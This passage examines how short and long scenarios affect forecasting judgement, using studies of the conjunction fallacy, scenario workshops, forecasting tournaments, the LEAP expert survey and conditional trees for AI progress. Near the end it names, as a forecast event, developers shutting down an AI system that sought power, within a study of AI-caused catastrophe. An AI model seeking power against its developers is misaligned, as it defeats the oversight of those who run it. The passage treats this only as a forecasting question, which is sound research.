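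If authors appeal to the class but decide only after the events what counts as "something like it", they can claim success whatever happens. They need to say beforehand which details matter. A narrative does this badly, as the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges, because the text doesn't show which parts the authors are confident about or which parts the conclusion depends on. The organisation, which produced *AI 2027*, relies on footnotes and supplements to provide that information.

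### Morgan and Keith's objection

Morgan and the physicist David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines make people worse at judging uncertainty. Their subject was projections of energy use and carbon emissions, for which analysts often wrote a few elaborate stories without giving probabilities. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, and detail makes a story easier to imagine. Each added detail therefore makes the story seem more likely, even though the story becomes less likely. Detail also makes it harder to think of other ways the same outcome could happen, so stories meant to widen people's view of the future may narrow it.

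Energy forecasters had reason to worry about narrow ranges. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making looked back at forecasts of US energy use in 2000 that were made between 1960 and 1980. Even those with fairly wide uncertainty bands missed the actual figure. In laboratory studies, people's ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it between 5% and 50% of the time.

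This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that storylines cause it. The laboratory subjects estimated things like the length of the Panama Canal, with no story involved. The Center itself asked workshop participants whether Morgan and Keith's concerns were overblown. More direct evidence comes from experiments on the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a plainer version of it.

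Morgan's alternative is called bounding analysis. An analyst picks a quantity, lists all the developments that could make it high and, separately, all that could make it low, and then has critics revise the lists repeatedly. For the year in which Larkfield automates its research, the late list might include a chip shortage, a lawsuit and a safety scare. The early list might include a cheaper training method or a merger with Tarn. Each item is a partial scenario, with a cause and an effect but no sequence of events around them. The lists encourage people to keep looking for other routes to an outcome, which a finished story can stop them from doing.

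### Contradictions and checks

It is hard to tell from such a list whether its items fit together. While writing its prescriptive scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, an AI system that is better than the best human programmers and much faster. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, and that much of it did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to the earlier part of the story to develop it. This also changed which policies they considered most urgent now.

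That benefit is real, and a reader can verify it by following the reasoning, but it probably didn't require a full scenario. The contradiction involved only a pause and the technology it depended on, so a two-sentence sketch could have exposed it if somebody had asked what the pause required. The harder part is thinking to ask, and writing out the months before the agreement makes the question difficult to avoid. The AI Futures Project says more detail is better but thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

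Detail also makes a view easier to check. *AI 2027* was meant to let people state their disagreements publicly and work out years later who had been right. Alexander hoped that readers who thought it totally wrong would write their own version. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, partly because he could not boast about being right unless he had registered a prediction. But this benefit comes from precision more than from length, and the one-sentence scenario about Larkfield is easier to score than many long stories.

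The AI Futures Project agrees with much of Morgan and Keith's diagnosis. It warns that writers can become more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over, and that they can become too attached to one scenario because they have imagined it thoroughly. Its remedies are outside reviewers and more scenarios. But writing more scenarios takes more work, so writers still need a way to decide which details are worth adding.

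### When a sketch is enough

A partial scenario is enough for a decision if the omitted detail would not change which option is best. This applies a standard idea from decision theory, the value of information. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) credits Howard (1966) and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) with defining it as the difference between the expected payoff with the information and without it.

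Suppose officials are choosing between two policies for the Larkfield story. Under option A, they rely on Larkfield's lead over Tarn to give it time to slow down and work on safety. Under option B, they negotiate common rules for both companies. Their sketch doesn't cover whether somebody steals the weights of Larkfield's best model, but they put the chance at 30%. A theft would destroy the lead, so option A has a value of 10, in arbitrary units, if there is no theft and 2 if there is. Option B has a value of 7 either way.

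| Policy | No theft (70%) | Theft (30%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| B throughout | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| A, switching to B after a theft | 10 | 7 | 9.1 |

Based on the sketch alone, A has the higher expected payoff, 7.6 against 7. If the officials write out the theft branch, they can see that A is the wrong policy there and plan to switch if the theft happens. That raises the expected payoff to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, a gain of 1.5. A perfect forecast of whether the theft would happen would give them no more than that. The gain comes from switching, so writing out the branch adds nothing if the officials would have switched anyway.

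They can switch only if they notice the theft while B is still worth 7. If they have an even chance of noticing, the gain halves to 0.75. Switching to B on a false alarm lowers the result by 3. If half of the futures without a theft produced a false alarm, the loss would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.05, most of the 1.5 gained with perfect detection. The theft branch therefore has to include how anyone finds out about the theft. In *AI 2027*, an AI system monitoring network traffic detects the Chinese theft of a model, and the company tells the White House. The copying takes less than two hours, so such an alarm might come too late to save the weights but early enough to change policy.

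Now suppose B would be worth only 1 after a theft, perhaps because whoever has the weights would ignore the rules. A is then better in both branches, so the officials should choose it whether or not they describe the theft. More detail would not change their choice unless it suggested a third option. If they thought of one worth 6 after a theft, planning to switch to it would raise expected value by 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2.

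A better estimate of the chance of theft can also be useless. If the officials have to commit to one policy and can't switch, A beats B when 10 − 8p is greater than 7, where p is the probability of theft, so A is the better choice if p is below 37.5%. If they are sure that p is between 10% and 35%, a better estimate won't change their choice, but it could if p might be as high as 50%.

### Choosing what to complete

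Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, developed this kind of calculation to decide how to improve an unfinished decision model. They distinguish between improving the model's numbers, defining its events and options in finer detail, and adding new factors or connections. Their example is a host choosing whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. The host could get a better estimate of the chance of rain, distinguish drizzle from a downpour, consider renting a tent, or consult a weather service.

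With these payoffs, holding the party outdoors is better if the chance of rain is below a threshold slightly under 40%. If the host thinks a better estimate could fall anywhere from 30% to 50%, getting it is worth about 0.02 on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. If it could only fall between 42% and 50%, it would be worth nothing, because the host would hold the party indoors regardless.

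The same reasoning gives a rule for scenarios. For each gap in a sketch, the writer asks whether some plausible way of filling it would make a different option best. If so, its value is roughly the chance of that happening, times the gain from switching, times the chance of noticing in time. The writer completes the gaps with the highest value for the work involved. Here are three gaps in a sketch about Larkfield, with invented numbers and no false alarms:

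| Missing event | Chance | Gain from switching | Chance of noticing in time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | 30% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Tarn hires Larkfield's research leads | 80% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| The government takes over Larkfield | 10% | 6 | 100% | 0.60 |

The most likely event is the least useful to write about, because the officials would do the same thing either way. The takeover is unlikely, but it might still deserve attention before the theft if working it out took a day and working out the theft took a week. Detail about how officials could detect a theft might be worth more than further detail about how the thieves did it.

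The calculation treats each gap separately, so it can miss gaps that matter only in combination, like the three conditions that together defeated the Californian water agency's plan. The writer also has to guess what the work will reveal before doing it. Poh and Horvitz rely on experienced analysts' intuitions for this, and note that people sometimes recognise an important distinction only days or months after building a model. The AI Futures Project could not have put the missing verification technology in such a table, because its writers did not yet know it was missing. It therefore makes sense to sketch every branch before using the table to decide which ones to write in full.

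## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested claims like Morgan and Keith's about the effects of storylines, mostly using scenarios about a sentence long. The results therefore apply more directly to partial scenarios than to long narratives like *AI 2027*.

### A story that seems likelier than its ending

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated how likely various events were in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. By the conjunction rule, both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983)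 reported that the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found smaller differences when they asked the forecasters about oil, and when they asked 245 Canadian students about a flood.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate for the event with its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
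| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Adding a single causal link raised the estimates, even though the scenario was still only one sentence long.

Each person saw only one version, so the results don't show which group was further from the truth. The analysts who read only about the break in relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, the story reminded the other group of a real danger, and 0.14% was the worse estimate. Tversky and Kahneman think people overestimate events that are easy to picture, underestimate those that aren't, or do both. A sketch could therefore correct an oversight or cause an overestimate, and the reader might not be able to tell which.

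The error is clear when the same person compares both versions and judges the more detailed one more probable. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". They may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. But when the researchers changed it to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

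Expertise didn't prevent the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Nearly all the doctors who were asked said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms. But the researchers designed these problems to produce errors, so 91% is not an estimate of how often doctors make this mistake in practice.

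### Which details raise the estimate

Whether an added detail makes a story seem more likely can depend on how it relates to the rest of the story. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F, whom a health survey had picked at random from the men of British Columbia. 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Another 90 students read a version in which a second man, Mr G, was the one over 55. The individual facts were just as likely as before, but Mr G's age was unrelated to Mr F's heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

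Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, much as adding a cause does. Students read about Mr P, a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and ranked four possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In similar problems, adding a cause or motive tended to raise the estimate if it explained the event well, was fairly likely itself, and wasn't obvious beforehand. Adding a detail that clashes with the rest lowers the estimate. People thought a man was less likely to be both bored by music and a hobby jazz player than to be either.

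Scenario writers look for the kind of cause that raises estimates. In the one-paragraph Larkfield scenario, for example, the company records its researchers' decisions and trains a model on them. This is a reasonable explanation of how the company automates its research, and many readers wouldn't have thought of it. The better a writer is at finding such steps, the more readers may overestimate the story's likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman expected long chains of plausible events to have this effect too, but their experiments on future events added only one cause at a time, so the results don't show whether a twentieth cause would raise estimates as much as the first.

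### Imagining the outcome

A story that explains nothing can also raise an estimate. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely, presumably because people came up with causes for it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that the event might simply have become easier to imagine. In the first of two experiments, which involved 97 undergraduates, imagining Jimmy Carter winning the coming US presidential election made his victory seem more likely.

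Kahneman and Tversky later named a related habit the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it. This differs from judging by how easily examples come to mind, because people can imagine something that has never happened, such as a company automating all its research. The heuristic often works, since an event that could happen in many ways is usually easy to imagine. But describing one of those ways to people makes the event easier for them to imagine without making it more likely.

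The heuristic also favours outcomes that follow one clear path over those that can come about in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan, which succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways. Even if success and failure are equally probable, success makes the more convincing story. Larkfield's automation could similarly seem more likely than a delay, which could have many different causes.

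Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a more general account. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. They then see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for more in ways that favour that outcome over the alternatives. Koehler concluded that any task that makes people treat a possibility as true increases their confidence in it.

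If this is right, some common uses of partial scenarios carry the risk even when the scenarios describe very little. A team that works backward from an ending has to assume the ending first. A forecaster who estimates what would follow if Larkfield automated its research assumes the automation. Neither task involves estimating how likely the assumption is, but the forecaster may well believe in it more by the end. It would be safer to write down the assumption's probability before starting.

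### More possibilities than 100% allows

The political scientist Philip Tetlock had experts do scenario exercises and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

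The stories could be very short. In one of Tetlock's examples, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the US. Each step is vivid and plausible, and Tetlock writes that "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The problem came from splitting one outcome into several specific ones and overestimating the probability of each. A list of one-sentence scenarios could cause this error as easily as a set of long ones, and perhaps more easily, because a team can produce more of them.

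The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which were wrong whatever happened. Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts take a break-up more seriously was bound to hurt their accuracy. The same exercise about the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made experts more accurate.

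Tetlock's other main finding was that "foxes", who are open-minded, generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on a theory. This makes it more surprising that the scenario exercise misled foxes most, especially when they were judging their own specialty. Hedgehogs were more likely to dismiss strange possibilities, which protected them in this case. Tetlock's results suggest that opening people's minds, as scenario consultants often promise to do, might be harmful for those who are already open-minded.

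### Better choices and unchanged confidence

Studies of scenario planning as a complete method have found more benefits. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as gains rather than losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, so this result may show only that they felt better about them.

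In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and other experts judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. The scenarios were much fuller than those in the laboratory studies. Before the workshop, each expert received a brochure with a detailed narrative and charts for one scenario. At the workshop, the experts watched a video about that scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region and voted on the investments. They then watched videos of all the scenarios and compared how the investments had done in each.

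Average confidence barely changed. At one agency, a port, experts' average confidence in their recommendations was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards, although 70% of the individual judgements had changed. Phadnis and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with contradictory results. Schoemaker (1993) found that business students widened their forecast ranges after using scenarios, which indicates less confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. These studies give little support to the idea that scenarios reliably correct overconfidence.

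The workshop results don't have a simple cause either. The agencies wanted to use everyone's advice, so there was no control group. Some of the changes may have been noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question a few days later.

After working with a single scenario, experts tended to move in the direction it favoured. Among the judgements that changed at the port, 63% became more favourable if the investment was useful in the expert's scenario, compared with 47% overall. If the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. This evidence that one scenario can sway experts is partly circular, because the researchers classed an investment as useful or wasteful according to the votes of the group using that scenario, so each expert had helped to decide how it was classed.

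Experts who were already certain changed only 37% of their judgements, about half the overall rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios may have to be highly elaborate, with good arguments for how and why events unfold, to influence senior executives. If so, full scenarios would have an important advantage over partial ones, but the researchers couldn't test this because all their scenarios were elaborate. They also note a simpler explanation for part of the result, which is that someone who is already certain can't become more certain, even if the scenario agrees with them.

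The third workshop produced the clearest benefit. Experts chose among four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure and deciding later. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. Moving towards flexibility makes sense if people have realised that they can't tell which future is coming. This shift is also more useful in practice than a change in confidence, because a flexible plan may work even in a future that none of the scenarios described.

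### The missing experiment on length

Nobody appears to have written one scenario at several lengths and compared the effects on judgement. Comparing the one-sentence stories with the workshops doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the workshops also had experts, videos, group discussion and several scenarios. None of these experiments used a scenario about AI.

Such a test could use the three versions of the Larkfield story. Researchers would assign forecasters at random to read the sentence, the paragraph, the outline or nothing, and then ask everyone how likely Larkfield is to automate its research by December 2028. Comparing the sentence with nothing would show the effect of imagining the outcome. Comparing the paragraph with the sentence would show what a causal account adds. The outline's effect would be harder to interpret because the outline adds both detail and a second path,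 on which the board halts the research. A fifth group could read an outline of equal length with only one path.

The existing experiments suggest that shortening a scenario may reduce some harms but not others. Imagining an outcome can increase confidence in it without any detail, so even a one-sentence scenario could have this effect. For people to judge a story likelier than its own ending, the story needs some detail, usually a cause that fits. The inflated probability totals Tetlock found depend on the number of possibilities rather than the length of each. Replacing one full narrative with twenty sketches might therefore make readers less likely to overrate a story relative to its ending, but inflate their totals further.

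### Safeguards

The most common advice, to use several scenarios, has mixed results even in the simplest case, an optimistic scenario paired with a pessimistic one. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked people to forecast demand for products and decide how much to produce. Some saw only past demand, while others also received two scenarios for the product's prospects in the next period. Those with scenarios made less accurate forecasts and production decisions that were further from the best ones.

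The participants apparently focused on the scenario that matched the latest figure instead of weighing the two against each other. If recent demand was above average, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, even though the rise might have been chance. The short scenarios were therefore harmful because they made noise seem meaningful in data that people would have interpreted better without them. This is less of a concern for questions with no useful past data, including many about AI.

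A second scenario can also distort how people read the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index assuming a best or worst case. Some saw only that case, and others also saw its opposite. Seeing the opposite case pushed forecasts away from it (a contrast effect), even though it described a different future and shouldn't have mattered. A policymaker who reads about a catastrophe and a utopia together may therefore expect each to be more extreme than if they had read it alone.

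Several scenarios from the same team may also share a bias. Crawford ran laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduate students received real but one-sided views of the business environment before developing scenarios. These views could dramatically change how participants saw the future and what they wrote. A briefing paper at the start of a workshop could similarly bias every scenario the workshop produces.

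Making probabilities add up to 100% doesn't necessarily correct the judgement behind them. Suppose an expert gives a country a 70% chance of holding together and a 30% chance of breaking up. After imagining four ways it could break up, the expert gives each a 22% chance but leaves the chance of holding together at 70%. The total is 158%, as in Tetlock's exercise. Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the chance of a break-up at 56%, nearly double the original estimate. A better approach would be to start by dividing the original 30% among the four routes, and raise it only if one of them is a danger the expert had overlooked.

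Asking people to count cases has worked better, at least on simple problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about heart attacks in a health survey and varied only the form of the question:

| What students estimated | Share who made the conjunction error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of men | 65% |
| Percentages, including the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, including how many men were over 55 | 11% |

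A forecaster could adapt this by imagining 100 possible futures for Larkfield and asking in how many Larkfield automates its research, in how many its board votes to carry on, and in how many both happen. The adaptation is untested, and the futures are imaginary, whereas the men in a survey are real. But the exercise takes a minute and makes it obvious that the last number can't exceed either of the others.

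Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) ran a larger and more realistic test of scenario training, reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Both courses took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities, use decision trees and keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100%. The forecasters then spent several months predicting real political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

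The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, always saying 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. Overall, scenario training improved accuracy, but the gain was small and uneven. Among people working alone, those with scenario training averaged 0.41 in a question's first week, compared with 0.44 for those with no training, but both groups scored 0.40 in the middle two weeks.

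Forecasters sketched the scenarios themselves, for questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. The result is the best experimental evidence that partial scenarios can improve forecasts, though it can't show whether the improvement came from the new futures, the decision trees or the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%. Probability training, which taught people to check how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates, improved forecasts more. In the second year the researchers kept it and dropped the scenario course.

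## Short scenarios in expert surveys and forecasting questions

The forecasters in Mellers and Ungar's tournament wrote their own scenarios. A survey can instead give all respondents the same short scenario and ask how likely it is, which shows how much they disagree about AI progress. It can also ask what they would expect if the scenario came true, such as how fast the economy would grow. This separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about the effects of capable AI.

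### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. LEAP also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results.

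One of the first questions described three levels of AI ability that might exist at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used much the same scenarios in a later survey. In outline, they are:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
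| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Robots | They unload dishwashers in some homes | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can perform it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

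LEAP then asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute originally reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), as did the pseudonymous blogger titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question asked panelists to predict a vote, and a panelist's prediction of a vote can differ a lot from the probability they give the scenario.

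For example, suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

Another panelist, who trusts the whole panel to get it right, would give the same answer if he thought rapid progress had a 22.5% chance, which is more than twice the chance she gives it.

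Some respondents probably also misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages with the scenarios included. At least one superforecaster admitted having misunderstood it. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025 and now says experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives researchers something they can score. titotal accepts this but suggests also asking for the probability directly. That one extra question would have avoided most of the confusion.

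Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities, although they also left the final judgement to an imagined panel of experts. Their averages were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI experts in this survey, who came from AI companies and policy research, also considered the rapid scenario the least likely. All three figures for rapid progress in the table are lower than LEAP's 23%. Asking about votes could explain this difference if it inflates small probabilities, but the surveys also had different respondents and took place months apart.

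### Later waves

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. LEAP asked respondents when the rapid scenario would arrive, so they didn't have to choose among three descriptions. It also repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

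The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the median date without the assumption is between 2050 and 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in the ninth wave gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

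These panels may still be too cautious about how fast AI improves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. One example is from the eighth wave, in which the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed.

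### Assuming the scenario comes true

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the US economy under each scenario. They contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026. They kept answers from 69 economists and 52 AI experts, along with 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, so those who finished it were probably unusually interested in the subject. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and location to make them more representative.

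These are the median forecasts of annual economic growth for 2045–2049:

| Group | All things considered | If progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

With rapid progress, economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Before this survey, Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become.

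A rough calculation that treats the economists' medians as one person's average forecasts shows how this is possible. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and would bring 3.5% growth, growth in the other two scenarios must average about 2.3% for the overall forecast to be 2.5%. Doubling the chance to 28% would raise the overall forecast by only 0.16 percentage points. Keeping it at 14% but expecting 7% growth under rapid progress, the economists' median for an optimistic outcome, would raise the overall forecast by 0.49 points.

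A single all-things-considered forecast could not have revealed this, and the scenarios only had to be a few paragraphs long. But the result depends on the scenarios specifying AI's abilities and not its adoption. Two economists who expect different regulation therefore appear to disagree about economic effects. If the scenarios had stated how many companies use AI, some of that disagreement would have appeared instead in the probabilities economists gave the scenarios.

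The assumption can be much shorter than these scenarios. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot that the evaluation group METR ran with the institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict AI's acceleration and its effects on society given various hypothetical test results. A test result describes even less of the surrounding world than a paragraph does, but it is easier to recognise when it happens.

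Groups can also work from short scenarios in person, as economists and forecasters did at an event called Threshold 2030. In another project, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, created four scenarios set in 2030 and used them to develop forecasting questions for a workshop. The workshop had about 20 participants, but only five or six answered each question on average. The organisers warned that the results might not be very stable. With so few answers, one person could easily shift a median.

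### Bundles and gaps

A scenario that covers research, software, art and robots can come partly true. In the slow scenario, household robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard argued in 2025 that this scenario was already extremely aggressive, partly because Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both views could have been partly right, since the critics were looking at robots and others may have been looking at software. The software results from May 2026 make the slow scenario's claims about programming look modest, but they provide little evidence about household robots.

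LEAP asks respondents for the best overall match and tells them that progress may be uneven. This lets them answer, but each has to decide how much robots matter compared with software, so two people who agree about every ability could choose different scenarios.

There are also gaps between the scenarios. Suppose that in 2030 AI can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take a day but few that take five. This is more than the slow scenario describes and less than the moderate one. There is also no separate scenario for a complete standstill or for superintelligence, so people who expect a standstill have to choose "slow" and those who expect superintelligence have to choose "rapid". Growth forecasts that assume the rapid scenario may therefore cover anything from capable assistants in every factory to a world that economists cannot model.

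Bouchard wanted the lowest option to describe little or no progress. The LEAP author said that adding scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that the question wasn't meant to cover extremes. Splitting "slow" into "slow" and "standstill" might also make the two together seem likelier than "slow" did alone, since Tetlock's experts raised an outcome's total probability when they considered several versions of it. The institute could test for this effect by giving half the panel three options and the other half four.

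Respondents fill in missing details even when the scenario is a single sentence. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The second question may have made people think about laws, customs and the cost of replacing workers, even though an occupation might seem to be only a collection of tasks. Researchers can't tell from the dates alone which factors each person considered. This is one reason to ask for written explanations, of which Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words.

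### Conditional trees

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by breaking a long-term question into single events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find the most useful ones. A conditional tree is a simple network of events that forecasters expect to be informative about a final outcome. The method works like this:

1. Choose the outcome, which the researchers call the ultimate question.
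2. Ask experts for earlier events that would change their forecast of it.
3. For each event, ask for its probability and for the probability of the outcome with and without it.
4. Rank the events by how much learning about each would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

A common measure for the last step is the value of information. If p is the probability of the outcome, its uncertainty in bits is

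H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. If an event has probability q, and the outcome has probability p₁ with the event and p₀ without it, the value of finding out whether the event happens is

H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Suppose the ultimate question is whether Larkfield automates all its research by December 2028, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance. Three events could happen by the end of 2027:

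| Event | Chance of event | Chance of automation with it | Chance without it | Average change in forecast | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads accept four in five of the model's proposals | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20 points | 0.147 bits |
| The model can predict large experiments from small ones | 10% | 75% | 25% | 9 points | 0.070 bits |
| Tarn hires Larkfield's research leads | 80% | 31% | 26% | 1.6 points | 0.001 bits |

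For the first event, the calculation is 0.881 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.147. The second event would change the forecast most if it happened, but it probably won't, and its absence would lower the forecast by only five points. A measure that ignores an event's probability would rank the second event first, because that event is seven times as likely in futures where Larkfield automates its research as in futures where it doesn't, compared with 2.3 times for the first event.

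The answers can also be checked for consistency. In each row, the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance that each applies, equals the original 30%. If a forecaster's answers don't match in this way, at least one of them needs to change. The ranking reflects only effects on beliefs, however, and an event that changes a forecast a lot may not change any decision.

McCaslin and colleagues used the method to study whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts as well as skilled generalist forecasters. The most informative earlier events included developers shutting down an AI system because it sought power, and deep-learning revenue doubling every two years until 2030. Anyone can now forecast the outcome, four of these events and the links between them in Metaculus' *Conditional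 Trees* (2024).

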